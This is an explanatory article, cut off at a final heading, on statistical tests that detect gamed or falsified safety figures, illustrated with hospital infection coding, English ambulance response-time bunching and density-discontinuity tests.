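# Statistical signs that reported safety figures have been gamed

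## What a statistical sign of gaming is

A safety indicator is a number that an organisation reports regularly to show how safe an activity or system is. Some indicators carry a reward or a penalty. In the United States, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, scores hospitals on harm that patients suffer during their stay, including bloodstream infections from central lines and urinary infections from catheters. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, cuts payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores, under the rule in its *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*. This penalty programme continues in fiscal year 2027, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *CMS Fiscal Year 2027 Acute Care Hospital and Long-Term Care Hospital* (2026). Medicare cannot observe the wards directly, so it relies on hospitals to report their own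 infections.

Indicators also serve as evidence in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, ties each indicator to a claim in that argument and counts a reading on the wrong side of the indicator's threshold as a violation of the claim.

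Gaming means improving a reported indicator in ways that do not improve what it is meant to measure. Falsification is the narrower case of putting something untrue into a record. A statistical sign of gaming is a pattern in the data that gaming would produce and honest reporting rarely would. The search for such signs belongs to a field that *Forensic Economics* (Zitzewitz 2012) describes as new and devoted to hidden behaviour, including teachers who cheat on exams and road builders who skimp on materials.

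Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, point out that when an organisation reports meeting a target, four different situations are possible. All may be well. The organisation may have done well on what the target covers and badly on everything else. It may have met the target in a way that defeats the target's purpose. Or it may have missed the target and hidden the failure through ambiguous reporting or fabrication. The headline figure is seldom enough to tell these situations apart, so an analyst has to examine the underlying data.

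### Four ways to improve a figure

The most direct way to game a figure is to alter the record. Since October 2008 Medicare has refused to pay for treating certain infections that patients acquire in hospital. It still pays if the infection was present on admission, which usually means staff detected it within 48 hours. A clerk who changes a detection time from 50 hours to 47 turns an unpaid case into a paid one. Many such changes produce bunching, an excess of cases on the favourable side of the threshold, usually with a shortage on the other side. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) shows a spike at eight minutes in one English service's response times. Invented values leave different traces, such as repeated sequences, impossible numbers or too little variation.

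A hospital can also move a case to another category without changing any measurement, for example by coding an infection caught on the ward as one the patient arrived with. Bastani, Goh and Bayati, in *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, estimate that more than 10,000 of the nearly 60,000 yearly Medicare claims for infections present on admission (18.5%) were actually for hospital-acquired infections, at a cost to Medicare of $200 million. They take no position on intent, since poor communication between nurses and the staff who code the claims could have the same result. Relabelling should reduce the penalised category's share of all cases and increase a neighbouring category's share by about the same amount.

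Omitting the case lowers that sum. Bastani and colleagues distinguish this from relabelling because it probably arises through a different mechanism and calls for different remedies. If people omit mainly cases near a reporting cutoff (the value or condition that decides whether a case must be reported), a gap should appear just on the reportable side. Omission spread evenly over all cases is much harder to see because the distribution keeps its shape and only the count falls, as it would if safety had improved. Bevan and Hamblin report that Scotland's published hospital waiting figures left out large numbers of waiting patients. No analysis of those figures alone could have identified the missing patients. Detecting such omissions depends on a second source that the reporting organisation does not control.

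Managers can also redirect work towards cases near the target while keeping every record accurate. Some English ambulance services allegedly concentrated vehicles in densely populated areas, where crews could reach most calls in time, at the expense of rural patients. Eye clinics in Bristol met a target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, cite an estimate that at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Redirecting work should produce a broad cluster of results near the target, without the sharp edge that altered records tend to leave, and worse results for cases far from the target or not covered by it. Organisations that comfortably beat the target can add to the cluster because, as Bevan and Hood note, the target gives them a reason to let their performance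 slip.

Online platforms can do something similar. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, use a formal model to show that a platform can improve a harm score by recommending equivalent versions of the same harmful content that score better. The platform has changed its behaviour and reported it accurately, but users are no safer.

### The logic that the tests share

Every test for these patterns follows the same steps. The analyst states how honest data should look, measures how far the reported data differ from that, works out whether chance could explain the difference, and then looks for other explanations.

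The 48-hour window can serve as an example, with invented numbers. An auditor has the infection records of a large hospital group, including the hour at which staff detected each infection. She draws a histogram, a bar chart in which each bar shows the number of cases in an equal range of values, here one hour. With enough data and narrow enough bars, the outline approaches a smooth curve called the density, whose height shows how concentrated the cases are at each value. No biological process changes at hour 48, so the curve for honestly recorded data should not jump there. She estimates how tall the bars near the threshold should be from the bars further away on both sides. This estimate is a counterfactual distribution, which shows how the data would look if nobody had responded to the threshold. Suppose that it gives 100 cases for the last hour inside the window, and that the records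 contain 130.

Counts also move by chance. If events happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in any one period follows the Poisson distribution, and its typical deviation from the average is the square root of the average. For an average of 100, that is 10 cases. The standard error is the typical chance error in any figure calculated from data, such as a count, a rate or the height of a jump. The excess of 30 is therefore three standard errors, or slightly fewer once the auditor allows for the uncertainty in her estimate of 100.

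The p-value, about 0.002 here, is the probability that chance would produce a departure at least this large if the honest description were correct. It is not the probability that the hospital is honest, which also depends on how common gaming is and on what else could have made the bar that tall. The calculation also assumes that counts follow a Poisson distribution, but infections spread from patient to patient, so real counts tend to vary more than that distribution allows.

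A test can flag honest data, which is a false positive, or miss real gaming. An auditor who investigates every p-value below 0.05 accepts a false alarm for about one honest hospital in 20, so a search through hundreds of hospitals can produce many false alarms. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects gaming of a given size. If staff had moved only 10 cases into that hour, the 0.05 rule would detect this less than a quarter of the time. With ten times as many records and the same 10% excess, it would detect the gaming more than nine times in ten.

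Statistical tests have little power to detect gaming when accidents are rare. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) attach to every indicator an exposure, the amount of activity over which events are counted. Their example is at most one sideways runway departure in a million aircraft taxi operations. If the true average were one per million operations, a Poisson distribution would give no departures in 37% of such periods, so an operator could conceal a single departure without leaving a statistical trace.

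Both kinds of error appear in the screening that John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist and journal editor, carried out on medical trials. It is unusually clear what honest data should look like in these trials, because patients are allocated at random, so the treatment groups should differ in age, height and so on only by chance. His 2012 analysis of one researcher's trials prompted an investigation that ended in 172 retractions, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*. Carlisle later applied the same method to 526 submitted trials in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020). About five should have had a p-value below 0.01 by chance, and 25 did. But he found false data by any means in 73 trials, and a screen on p-values alone would have passed 61 of them, because their p-values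 were above 0.01.

Few safety indicators have a benchmark as firm as random allocation, so the analyst needs another way to estimate what honest figures would look like. Bastani and colleagues could not compare hospital infections before and after the 2008 payment rule, because earlier claims did not distinguish infections acquired in hospital from those present on admission, so they compared states instead. Some states had strict rules on reporting such infections accurately, and hospitals there scored better on quality of care. If all claims were honest, those hospitals should have reported fewer infections acquired in hospital and more present on admission. The claims contradicted this expectation. The specific conclusion that hospitals in the other states relabelled cases, rather than failing to report them, depends on the assumption that unmeasured differences in patients' health hardly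 matter. The study adjusts for many measured risks, which makes the assumption plausible without proving it.

A pattern that isn't due to chance can still have an innocent cause. A hospital that reports many infections present on admission and few of its own may be gaming, but it may also give better care, detect infections sooner or treat sicker patients. In the invented example, a ward that tests everyone shortly before the window closes will find infections at hour 47 that it would otherwise have found at hour 50. The histogram will then have the same excess and shortage as if a clerk had changed the times. Rounding can also cause heaping, a pile-up at a round number, if nurses write "two days" and the software stores 48 hours.

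A tiny p-value does not prove deceit either. The baseline figures of PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet, gave a p-value below 10⁻²¹, and the journal retracted the paper. Carlisle nonetheless counts it as the only one of his earlier detections that was not caused by deceit. He uses p-values to decide where to look and holds that no value by itself indicates fabrication. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* similarly states that published data can reveal errors and improbable patterns, but only an investigation can find the reason for them.

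### What survives when records become totals

How much data the organisation releases determines which of these patterns an outsider can look for. Record-level data have one row for each case. Many regulators publish only one figure per organisation, such as a yearly infection rate, and sometimes the public sees only a total for each quarter or year.

| Practice | Record-level data | One figure per organisation | One total over time |
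|---|---|---|---|
| Altering records | Bunching at the threshold; odd digits or repeated values | Organisations crowded just past the pass mark | Abrupt improvement, or a series that varies too little |
| Moving cases | Labels changed after the event, if earlier versions survive | Unusual ratio between two categories | Opposite shifts in two categories, if the total has a breakdown |
| Omitting cases | Gap beside the reporting cutoff | Count too low against an outside source | Fall in the count, with no shape left to examine |
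| Redirecting work | Broad crowding near the line, worse results far from it | Good results on the target beside poor results elsewhere | Targeted figure improves while untargeted ones do not |

Carlisle's trials give some idea of how much aggregation hides. He found false data in 44% of the trials for which he had spreadsheets of individual patient data and in 2% of those for which he had only summaries. This difference overstates the effect of aggregation, because at first he requested spreadsheets only for trials that already looked suspicious. It is fairer to compare trials before and after March 2019, when the journal began routinely requesting spreadsheets from the countries that submitted the most trials. The share of trials with a spreadsheet rose from 5% to 65%, and the share in which he found false data rose from 4% to 29%. Carlisle acknowledges that some of his verdicts rest on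 his own judgement, but Bramley (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, also found that spotting problematic trials often depends on individual patient data, which are frequently unavailable after publication.

When each organisation reports only one figure, there is no histogram of cases to examine, so the figures have to be compared between organisations. Mohsen Bayati, who co-wrote the infection study, proposed in a Medical Xpress article (2019) that federal auditors compare each hospital's ratio of infections present on admission to infections acquired in hospital, and start with the hospitals where it is highest. The ratio is useful for choosing which hospitals to audit, but it cannot replace the audit, because a hospital that is good at detecting infections on arrival would also have a high ratio.

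Chance is easy to exclude as the explanation for a change in a single national total, unlike a change in a small hospital's count. For 60,000 cases a year, the Poisson standard deviation is about 245 cases, or 0.4%, and almost any change of interest is larger than that. But a new laboratory test, an older population, a revised definition or real improvement can each move the total by several per cent. A single total has no internal distribution to check these explanations against, and a very small p-value for the change does not help distinguish them.

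## Too many cases just inside a target: ambulance response times

Response times at English ambulance services in the early 2000s are a well-documented case of bunching just inside a target. Regional organisations called trusts ran the services for the National Health Service (NHS), the UK's public health system. Control-room staff classed emergency calls as category A if they might be immediately life-threatening. The government wanted every trust to reach 75% of category A calls within eight minutes by March 2001.

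Bevan and Hamblin cite a Scottish study suggesting that faster ambulances would save more lives. In it, 6% of patients who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital survived to discharge, and the researchers estimated that arrival within five to eight minutes would have raised this to between 8% and 10%. But a patient's chance of survival doesn't change suddenly at eight minutes, so honestly recorded response times should show no jump there.

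Few trusts met the target until the government penalised them for missing it. From 2002 to 2005 the government published a rating of zero to three stars for each English ambulance trust. Under the rules for 2004–05, a trust that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls in time got six penalty points, enough for a zero rating, and a trust that reached between 65% and 74% got two. The chief executive of a zero-rated trust could be fired. Three trusts met the target in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 reported meeting it in 2004–05. The ratings had no eight-minute target for less urgent calls, and only one trust a year reached 75% of those within eight minutes. In Wales, which had the category A target but no star ratings, ambulances still reached fewer than 60% of category A calls in time.

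These comparisons suggest that the ratings changed what trusts reported, but they do not show how much of the change came from actual response times and how much from changes in how they were recorded.

### The shapes around eight minutes

The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health inspectorate, found that staff at one service had "corrected" response times from over eight minutes to under eight. It then reanalysed data from every English ambulance service and concluded that about a third had made such corrections.

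The inspectorate relied mainly on histograms of response times. In one service, the number of calls fell unevenly as response times lengthened, with no obvious change at eight minutes, as you would expect from honest records. Other services had a small step down at eight minutes, a steeper drop, a bulge around the target or a tall spike at exactly eight. Bevan and Hamblin think these patterns clearly imply that staff had recorded calls that took just over eight minutes as meeting the target.

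A tall spike is stronger evidence of gaming than a bulge. The spike is hard to explain by anything that crews did, because no way of dispatching vehicles makes them arrive at 8:00 rather than 7:50. A bulge could come from real efforts to arrive sooner, since controllers might have sent a second vehicle when a call was approaching eight minutes. The National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* (2011) found that the focus on speed did lead services to send several vehicles to the same incident, resulting in millions of unnecessary journeys.

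One service had a spike at every whole minute because its recording system was so poor that staff entered many times by hand, to the nearest minute. This was heaping, not gaming, but an analyst who looked only at eight minutes, without checking seven and nine, would have wrongly accused the service. Rounding can still distort the indicator. If 8:00 counts as a success, a call that took 8:20 becomes a success when someone rounds it to eight minutes.

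According to Public Finance's *Ambulance trusts fudge response data* (2003), the inspectorate estimated that the corrections improved a trust's performance by 2% to 6%, and blamed loose guidelines, poor understanding of the software, over-simple targets and fear of failure. Reported performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999, so Bevan and Hamblin conclude that most of the improvement was real. That is reasonable for the overall trend, but a few percentage points matter much more to a trust near the target. A trust that reports 76% when its true figure is 71% appears to meet the target but has missed it. Bevan and Hamblin are more troubled by other weaknesses, including large differences between trusts in what counted as category A, which a histogram of response times cannot reveal.

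### What later audits found

Whistle-blowers at one trust later contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, and the Department of Health audited all 31 trusts. In August 2006 it announced that six had misreported their response times. The health minister said patient safety had not suffered (Kirby, 2006, *Ambulance trusts 'reported 999 response times incorrectly'*).

Public Finance's *Trusts misreported response times* (2006) reports that auditors found timing errors in Cumbria, South Yorkshire, West Midlands and West Yorkshire. Either the clock started too late because someone had set the system to wait for a detailed diagnosis, or the clocks on different servers showed different times. In Staffordshire, the West Country and West Midlands, the main problem was that staff had changed a call's category afterwards to suit the response time.

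Starting the clock late does not produce a spike at eight minutes, and neither does moving late calls out of category A. A clock that always starts 30 seconds late shortens every recorded time by 30 seconds, which shifts the whole histogram to the left without changing its shape. Moving late calls out of category A leaves too few calls above eight minutes but adds none below it. To find a late clock, an auditor has to check the system's settings or compare its times with an independent record, such as a telephone log.

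The inspectorate had already caught at least three of the six trusts (South Yorkshire, West Midlands and West Yorkshire) deliberately changing response times in 2002–03, and it had found similar flaws at six others. The Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, reported in 2007 that control-room staff at Wiltshire's ambulance service had altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls and nearly 90 category B calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The inspectorate had already identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and the service had changed leadership at least twice since then.

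These later findings give some support to the inspectorate's earlier suspicions. They are an imperfect test of its method, because some of the later faults were of a different kind and audits can also miss faults. Wiltshire was not among the six trusts the Department named in August 2006, although its staff had been altering times until the month before.

In response, the Department decided that from April 2007 trusts could no longer alter their own control-room software. Suppliers had to make any relevant change, with the Department's approval.

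The eight-minute target lasted much longer, and still applied to life-threatening calls when the National Audit Office published *NHS Ambulance Services* (2017). English services now have to reach the most urgent calls in seven minutes on average, and 90% of them within 15 minutes, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times*. Moving one call under a threshold has no special effect on an average, so recording 8:05 as 7:59 only takes six seconds off that call. Starting the clock late has a larger effect because it shortens every recorded time. The 15-minute standard does have a threshold, so an analyst would now look for bunching just under 15 minutes. Nationally, services reached 90% of the most urgent calls within 14 minutes 41 seconds in May 2024, according to NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2024).

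### The inspectorate's test

Where a trust's histogram had a clear break at eight minutes, the inspectorate measured the break with a regression. It fitted a line to the number of category A calls at each recorded response time from 7:01 to 8:00, giving more weight to times with more calls. It then extended the line to 9:00 and added up the calls that the line predicted from 8:01 onwards.

Finally, the inspectorate compared this total with the recorded number of calls. It used a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the recorded number 95 times in 100 if the same line still holds after eight minutes. In most cases where the inspectorate judged the break significant, the recorded number fell outside the interval.

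In an invented example, a service has 6,000 category A calls. The line predicts 540 in the minute after the target, but the records contain 400. The shortage is 140 calls, or 2.3% of the total. If staff changed the recorded times of all 140 to fall inside the target, a reported performance of 76% should have been 73.7%, a miss. The overstatement could be smaller than 2.3 percentage points, because chance or faster driving may explain part of the shortage. It could also be larger, because the calculation leaves out altered calls that really took more than nine minutes.

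The estimate of 540 calls is more uncertain than a single figure suggests. Suppose that, without gaming, the count in this service would fall steadily from 10.5 calls per second at 7:00 to 8.5 at 9:00. That gives 600 calls in the minute before the target and 540 in the minute after. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, one minute of data gives only a rough estimate of the line's slope, and the 95% interval for the minute after the target runs from about 360 to 720. The recorded 400 calls would not be unusual. With ten times as many calls, the interval would be about 4,800 to 6,000, and a recorded 4,000 would lie well outside it. Real trusts were closer to this larger size, since Kirby's national figures for 2005–06 imply about 50,000 category A calls for the average trust.

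The inspectorate also chose which trusts to test by looking for a visible break in the histogram. This made it more likely to choose trusts whose histograms dipped after eight minutes by chance, so more than one in 20 of the honest trusts it tested would fall outside the interval.

A more serious weakness is that the line may be fitted to data that include the moved calls. The inspectorate fitted its line to the minute before the target, where someone who alters a late time is likely to move the call. The table shows the effect in the invented service when staff move 140 calls out of the minute after the target, leaving 400 there. The calculations use an ordinary unweighted regression and leave out random variation.

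| Where staff put the 140 calls | Prediction for 8:01–9:00 | Apparent shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7:01, outside the fitting window | 540 | 140 |
| Evenly from 7:01 to 8:00 | 680 | 280 |
| In the last ten seconds, 7:51 to 8:00 | about 1,380 | about 980 |
| In the first half-minute, 7:01 to 7:30 | about 260 | none |

When staff spread the calls evenly, the test counts each call twice, because the call is missing after the target and also raises the prediction. When they put the calls just inside the target, the line tilts upwards and the estimate becomes seven times too large. The inspectorate's weighting would make this error worse, since it gives more influence to the seconds with extra calls. When staff choose times early in the window, the line tilts downwards and hides the gaming completely.

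The test is therefore better at finding a break than at measuring it. People who alter a time of 8:10 probably change it to about 7:55, which would make the shortage look too large. If the inspectorate's upper estimate of 6% came from this regression, the true effect was probably smaller.

### The economists' bunching estimator

Economists avoid this problem by leaving the suspicious part of the histogram out of the fit. They developed the method to study income tax. When the tax rate rises at a certain income, some people report incomes at or just below that point, and the size of the pile-up should indicate how strongly people respond to the tax. *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2020) traces the approach to Saez (2010), Chetty and colleagues (2011), and Kleven and Waseem (2013).

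Applied to ambulances, the method starts by dividing response times into narrow bins, perhaps five seconds wide. Call the number of calls in bin j nⱼ, and the bin's distance from eight minutes zⱼ. The analyst excludes a window around the target, such as 7:30 to 9:00, and fits a polynomial to all the other bins:

ĉⱼ = β₀ + β₁zⱼ + β₂zⱼ² + … + βₚzⱼᵖ

The β values are numbers that the computer chooses to make the curve fit, and p, the degree, controls how flexible the curve can be. The analyst then continues the curve through the excluded window, where ĉⱼ serves as the counterfactual distribution. Two sums follow from it:

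Excess mass: B = sum of (nⱼ − ĉⱼ) over the bins in the window up to eight minutes

Missing mass: M = sum of (ĉⱼ − nⱼ) over the bins in the window above eight minutes

If staff only move calls from above the target to below it, the number of extra calls below (B) equals the number missing above (M). Analysts can therefore set the upper edge of the window by widening the window until B and M match. In the invented service, a good fit would put both at about 140, wherever in the window staff had put the calls.

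Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025), in *Searching for Smurfs*, adapted the method to test whether money launderers had learned the secret transaction size at which a Danish bank's system raises an alert, and were splitting large payments to stay below it. They added the excess and missing mass together and measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap, drawing 10,000 new random samples from their data and repeating the calculation on each. The result counted as evidence of splitting only if at least 95% of the estimates were above zero. They found no sign of splitting in the bank's real data.

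In their simulations, the test detected splitting of 0.1% of 250,000 transactions under two of three choices of window. With 50,000 transactions, it missed splitting on that scale but detected 0.5%. On this evidence, a year of calls from an average ambulance trust would be enough to detect alterations of the size that the inspectorate reported. However, detection would be harder with real calls, because response times don't follow the smooth bell curve used in the simulations. Each split payment also created about two new ones just below the threshold, whereas altering a call's recorded time creates no extra calls.

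The excess just inside a limit does not always match the shortfall beyond it. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, studied public purchasing in Colombia, where officials can use a simpler procedure if the estimated value is below a legal limit. The records contained 49,631 more purchases just below the small-purchase limit than the fitted curve predicted. All 80 combinations of polynomial degree and window showed an excess, ranging from 42,447 to 58,917, so only its size was uncertain. Missing purchases above the limit accounted for only 31% of the excess, even when the search extended to one and a half times the limit. Splitting larger purchases explained little of the rest. Some of it may have come from purchases that officials would otherwise have made through a different procedure.

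If the excess of ambulance calls just inside the target were larger than the shortage just beyond it, that would suggest that some of the extra calls really took far longer than the target or came from outside category A. A larger shortage would suggest that staff had deleted late calls or moved them to another category. An analyst who forces the two to match would lose this information and get their sizes wrong.

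The method can also find bunching that is not there. It assumes that the threshold does not affect the distribution far from it. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2018) shows that this assumption can fail when values for the same person or organisation are related from one year to the next. Standard methods detected bunching too often in simulations with household incomes, and overestimated it in real data on charities. The problem is more likely to affect yearly figures from the same organisations than individual emergency calls.

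### How much depends on the assumed curve

The main objection to the bunching estimator is that nobody observes the counterfactual distribution inside the window. Blomquist and colleagues explain the difficulty with one equation. Let K be the income at which the tax rate rises, let f(y) be the density of incomes without the rise, and let Δ be the furthest distance from which anyone moves down to K. The share of people at K is then:

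Share at K = ∫ f(y) dy, from y = K to y = K + Δ

The data provide the share, but both Δ and f inside the interval are unknown. A large pile-up could mean that people moved a long way, or that many people would have had incomes slightly above K anyway. Elasticity is the percentage by which reported income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra dollar. Blomquist and colleagues give three underlying distributions that produce exactly the same observed incomes with elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The shape assumed for the hidden part of the density therefore determines the estimate. Saez assumed a straight line, and Chetty and colleagues assumed a polynomial.

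Collecting more data does not solve this. Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, proves that different responses can produce the same observed distribution, including on both sides of the threshold, even if the hidden density is assumed to be fairly smooth. Huang also finds that a common type of confidence interval fails when few people bunch. If a sample contains no bunchers, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, as if it were certain that nobody responded.

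The choice of assumption can change the estimate a lot. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, re-estimated how strongly self-employed married Americans adjust their reported income to tax. Saez's method gave an elasticity of 0.77. A model that used more information about each taxpayer gave 0.55, and a method that only limited how steep the hidden density could be gave a minimum of 0.48. They argue that researchers should routinely report results under several assumptions, since no test can determine which one is correct.

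An ambulance auditor does not need an elasticity, but she needs the same hidden curve to count the altered calls. She can be more confident if she only wants to know whether anyone responded to the target. Blomquist and colleagues accept that a pile-up at a single point proves some response if the underlying distribution is continuous. A tall spike at eight minutes, in a service with no spikes at other minutes, meets this condition. A broader bulge would not prove a response, because the distribution of unaltered times might have a bulge there too. Density tests use the same idea to detect a jump without estimating how many cases moved.

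She can estimate the size by replacing the exact curve with a weaker assumption and accepting a range. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) takes this approach and notes that a falling density is often a natural assumption, because many thresholds lie in the upper tail of a distribution. The eight-minute target does too, since most ambulances arrive sooner.

In the invented service, the records outside the excluded window show 10 calls per second of response time at 7:30 and 8.5 at 9:00. If the true rate never rose between those times, the minute after the target must have contained between 510 and 600 calls. The records show 400, so 110 to 200 calls are missing from that minute, or 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points. If the service reported 76%, its true figure would be between 72.7% and 74.2%, before allowing for chance, which is below the target across the whole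 range.

Sometimes another set of records can replace the assumed curve. In Colombia the legal limits differ between public bodies and change every January with the minimum wage, while round numbers stay the same. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño could therefore use bodies with higher limits to estimate how many purchases there would normally be at a given value. The comparison was possible for two groups of bodies and gave an excess of 41,165 purchases, against 34,223 from the polynomial. They also checked for bunching where there should be none. There was no pile-up at the previous year's limit. Consulting contracts follow the same procedure at any value, and they had no excess at the higher limit that triggers an open tender.

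Records from before a target can serve the same purpose. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* tracks spikes in the last 15 minutes before a six-hour limit on hospital stays, starting in 2009, the year the target began. In England, less urgent ambulance calls offered a comparison within the same service, because they went through the same control rooms but had no eight-minute target in the star ratings. A break at eight minutes in category A alone would suggest that the target was the cause, while spikes in every category would suggest the recording system was. The two histograms may differ in shape because crews may drive more slowly to less urgent calls, but both should be smooth at eight minutes.

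## Tests for a jump in a distribution at a threshold

A density test checks whether the height of a distribution jumps at a given value. Unlike the bunching estimator, it does not require an estimate of the distribution that honest reporting would have produced. The analyst needs many records close to the threshold and a reason to think that, with honest reporting, records would be about equally dense just below and above it.

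Economists developed these tests to check a research method called the regression discontinuity design. To find out whether summer school helps pupils, for example, researchers can compare pupils who narrowly failed an exam, and had to attend, with pupils who narrowly passed. The comparison is unreliable if teachers raised selected pupils' scores above the pass mark. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, proposed testing for this manipulation, which should produce bunching at the pass mark. For an auditor of safety figures, finding this kind of manipulation is the main purpose of the test.

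### How the test works

To test for a jump in ambulance response times at a target of eight minutes, for example, an analyst first draws a very fine histogram in which no bar covers times from both sides of the threshold, because such a bar would blur the jump. A call recorded at exactly 8:00 meets the target, so it belongs in the last bar before the threshold. McCrary suggests starting with a bar width of twice the standard deviation of the data divided by the square root of the number of records. For 5,000 calls with a standard deviation of three minutes, that is about five seconds.

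Let c be the threshold, Xⱼ the midpoint of bar j, and Yⱼ its height, which is the share of all calls in the bar divided by the bar's width. The analyst then fits a straight line to the bars on each side separately. She uses only bars within a distance h of the threshold, called the bandwidth, and gives more weight to the nearer ones. On the late side, the computer chooses φ₁ and φ₂ to minimise this sum over the bars between c and c + h:

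Σ (1 − (Xⱼ − c)/h) × (Yⱼ − φ₁ − φ₂(Xⱼ − c))²

Here φ₂ is the slope of the line and φ₁ is its height at the threshold. That height is the estimate of f₊, the density just above the threshold. The same calculation on the other side gives f₋, the density just below. The size of the jump is the log difference in height:

θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

A value of zero means no jump. The standard error of the estimate is:

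SE = √[ (1/(nh)) × (24/5) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) ]

In this formula, n is the total number of records, including those far from the threshold, and h is in the same unit as the data, here minutes. The densities f₊ and f₋ are shares of all calls per minute of response time. The factor 24/5 comes from the weights and from fitting a slope at the edge of the data, where there are records on only one side. Dividing θ by its standard error gives t, and a t above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

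Suppose a service has 5,000 calls, the bandwidth is one minute, and the heights of the lines at the threshold are 0.10 for the line before it and 0.07 for the line after it. The log difference is ln 0.07 − ln 0.10 = −0.36, so the density of calls is 30% lower just after the threshold than just before it. The standard error is 0.15 and t is about −2.3. The next table changes the number of calls or the bandwidth while keeping the two heights the same.

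| Calls (n) | Bandwidth (h) | Standard error | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 minute | 0.48 | −0.7 |
| 5,000 | 30 seconds | 0.22 | −1.7 |
| 5,000 | 1 minute | 0.15 | −2.3 |
| 5,000 | 2 minutes | 0.11 | −3.3 |
| 50,000 | 1 minute | 0.05 | −7.4 |

With 500 calls, the test would detect this jump only about 11% of the time. With 50,000 calls, roughly a year of category A calls for an average trust, it would usually detect a drop as small as 12%.

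The test is also harder to evade than the inspectorate's regression when staff choose their false times cleverly. In the invented service from the previous section, moving 140 late calls to between 7:01 and 7:30 hid the gaming from that regression completely. With a one-minute bandwidth, the same move would shrink the log difference from −0.28 to −0.15, but the remaining jump could still be detected in a large service. The size of the jump is still a poor measure of how many calls staff altered, because moving the same 140 calls to the last ten seconds before the threshold would make it −1.04.

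McCrary tried the test on two kinds of vote. In elections to the US House of Representatives from 1900 to 1990, nobody could easily steer a result to just over half the votes, and the density of the Democratic candidate's margin had no significant jump at zero (log difference −0.06, standard error 0.11). In votes inside the House, members know how their colleagues will vote and can trade support. Across 35,052 such votes, the log difference at 50% was 0.52 (standard error 0.08), which makes the density just above half about 1.7 times the density just below. This is probably because members bargain over votes and the bills that reach the floor tend to be those expected to pass narrowly. The jump does not imply that anyone falsified a tally. A significant jump is evidence that people could steer cases to one side of the threshold, but the auditor still has to find out how.

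### Bandwidth and the later tests

The choice of bandwidth can change the test's result, as the three middle rows of the table show. A wide bandwidth includes more records, but distributions of honestly reported figures curve, so a straight line fitted over a wide range can miss the true height at the threshold. In McCrary's simulations with 1,000 records, halving the bandwidth reduced the average error in θ from −0.042 to −0.006 but raised its standard deviation from 0.18 to 0.26. The false-positive rate stayed between 4% and 7%, close to the intended 5%.

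McCrary prefers to choose the bandwidth by eye, with an automatic rule as a guide. For the House elections he used 0.02 where the rule gave 0.13. He asks researchers to report how far they depart from the rule, which is sensible but may not be enough in an audit, because an auditor who tries several bandwidths can report the one that gives the answer she expects. She should choose the rule before she sees the data and also show the results for other bandwidths.

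Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity*, removed the histogram, so there is no bar width to choose. Their test uses the cumulative distribution, the share of records at or below each value. The slope of that curve is the density, so they fit a polynomial to the curve on each side of the threshold and compare the two slopes there. Their software selects the bandwidth automatically, allows a different one on each side, and can correct for the error that curvature causes.

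One version of the test assumes that the two sides differ only in the height of the density, not in its slope or curvature. If that is true, the test has more power, but the assumption is doubtful for altered records because staff who move late calls to 7:55 change the shape of the distribution before the target as well as its height.

Two other tests need weaker assumptions about the curve. One, from *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics* (Bugni and Canay, 2018), takes the few records closest to the threshold and counts how many lie on each side. If the density is continuous, each record is about equally likely to fall on either side. The test needs at least six records to give a significant result at the 5% level, and with exactly six, all must fall on the same side.

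The coin-toss test works only with a small number of records because it doesn't account for the slope of the distribution. In the larger version of the invented service, honest times would put 6,000 calls in the minute before the target and 5,400 in the minute after. Testing all of them would produce what looked like overwhelming evidence of gaming, even though there was none.

The test in *Testing Density Discontinuity Using Spacings* (Firmin, 2026) measures distance instead. It finds how far one has to go from the threshold on each side to collect the same number of records, then divides the distance below by the sum of the two. This ratio is about one half when the densities are equal and about two thirds when the density is twice as high above the threshold. In the example with 5,000 calls, collecting 30 calls takes about 3.6 seconds before the target and 5.1 seconds after it. The ratio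 is 0.41, well within the range of chance for 30 calls a side. The auditor would need more than twice as many calls a side to distinguish this ratio from chance.

Each of these tests can mislead on some honest distributions. When Firmin simulated data without a jump at the threshold, the test by Cattaneo and colleagues gave too few false positives if the distribution was smooth and too many if there were spikes or steps nearby. The spacings test was accurate on smooth distributions, but in one especially difficult design it detected a jump 61.6% of the time. An auditor should look at the histogram before trusting any p-value.

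### Rounded records

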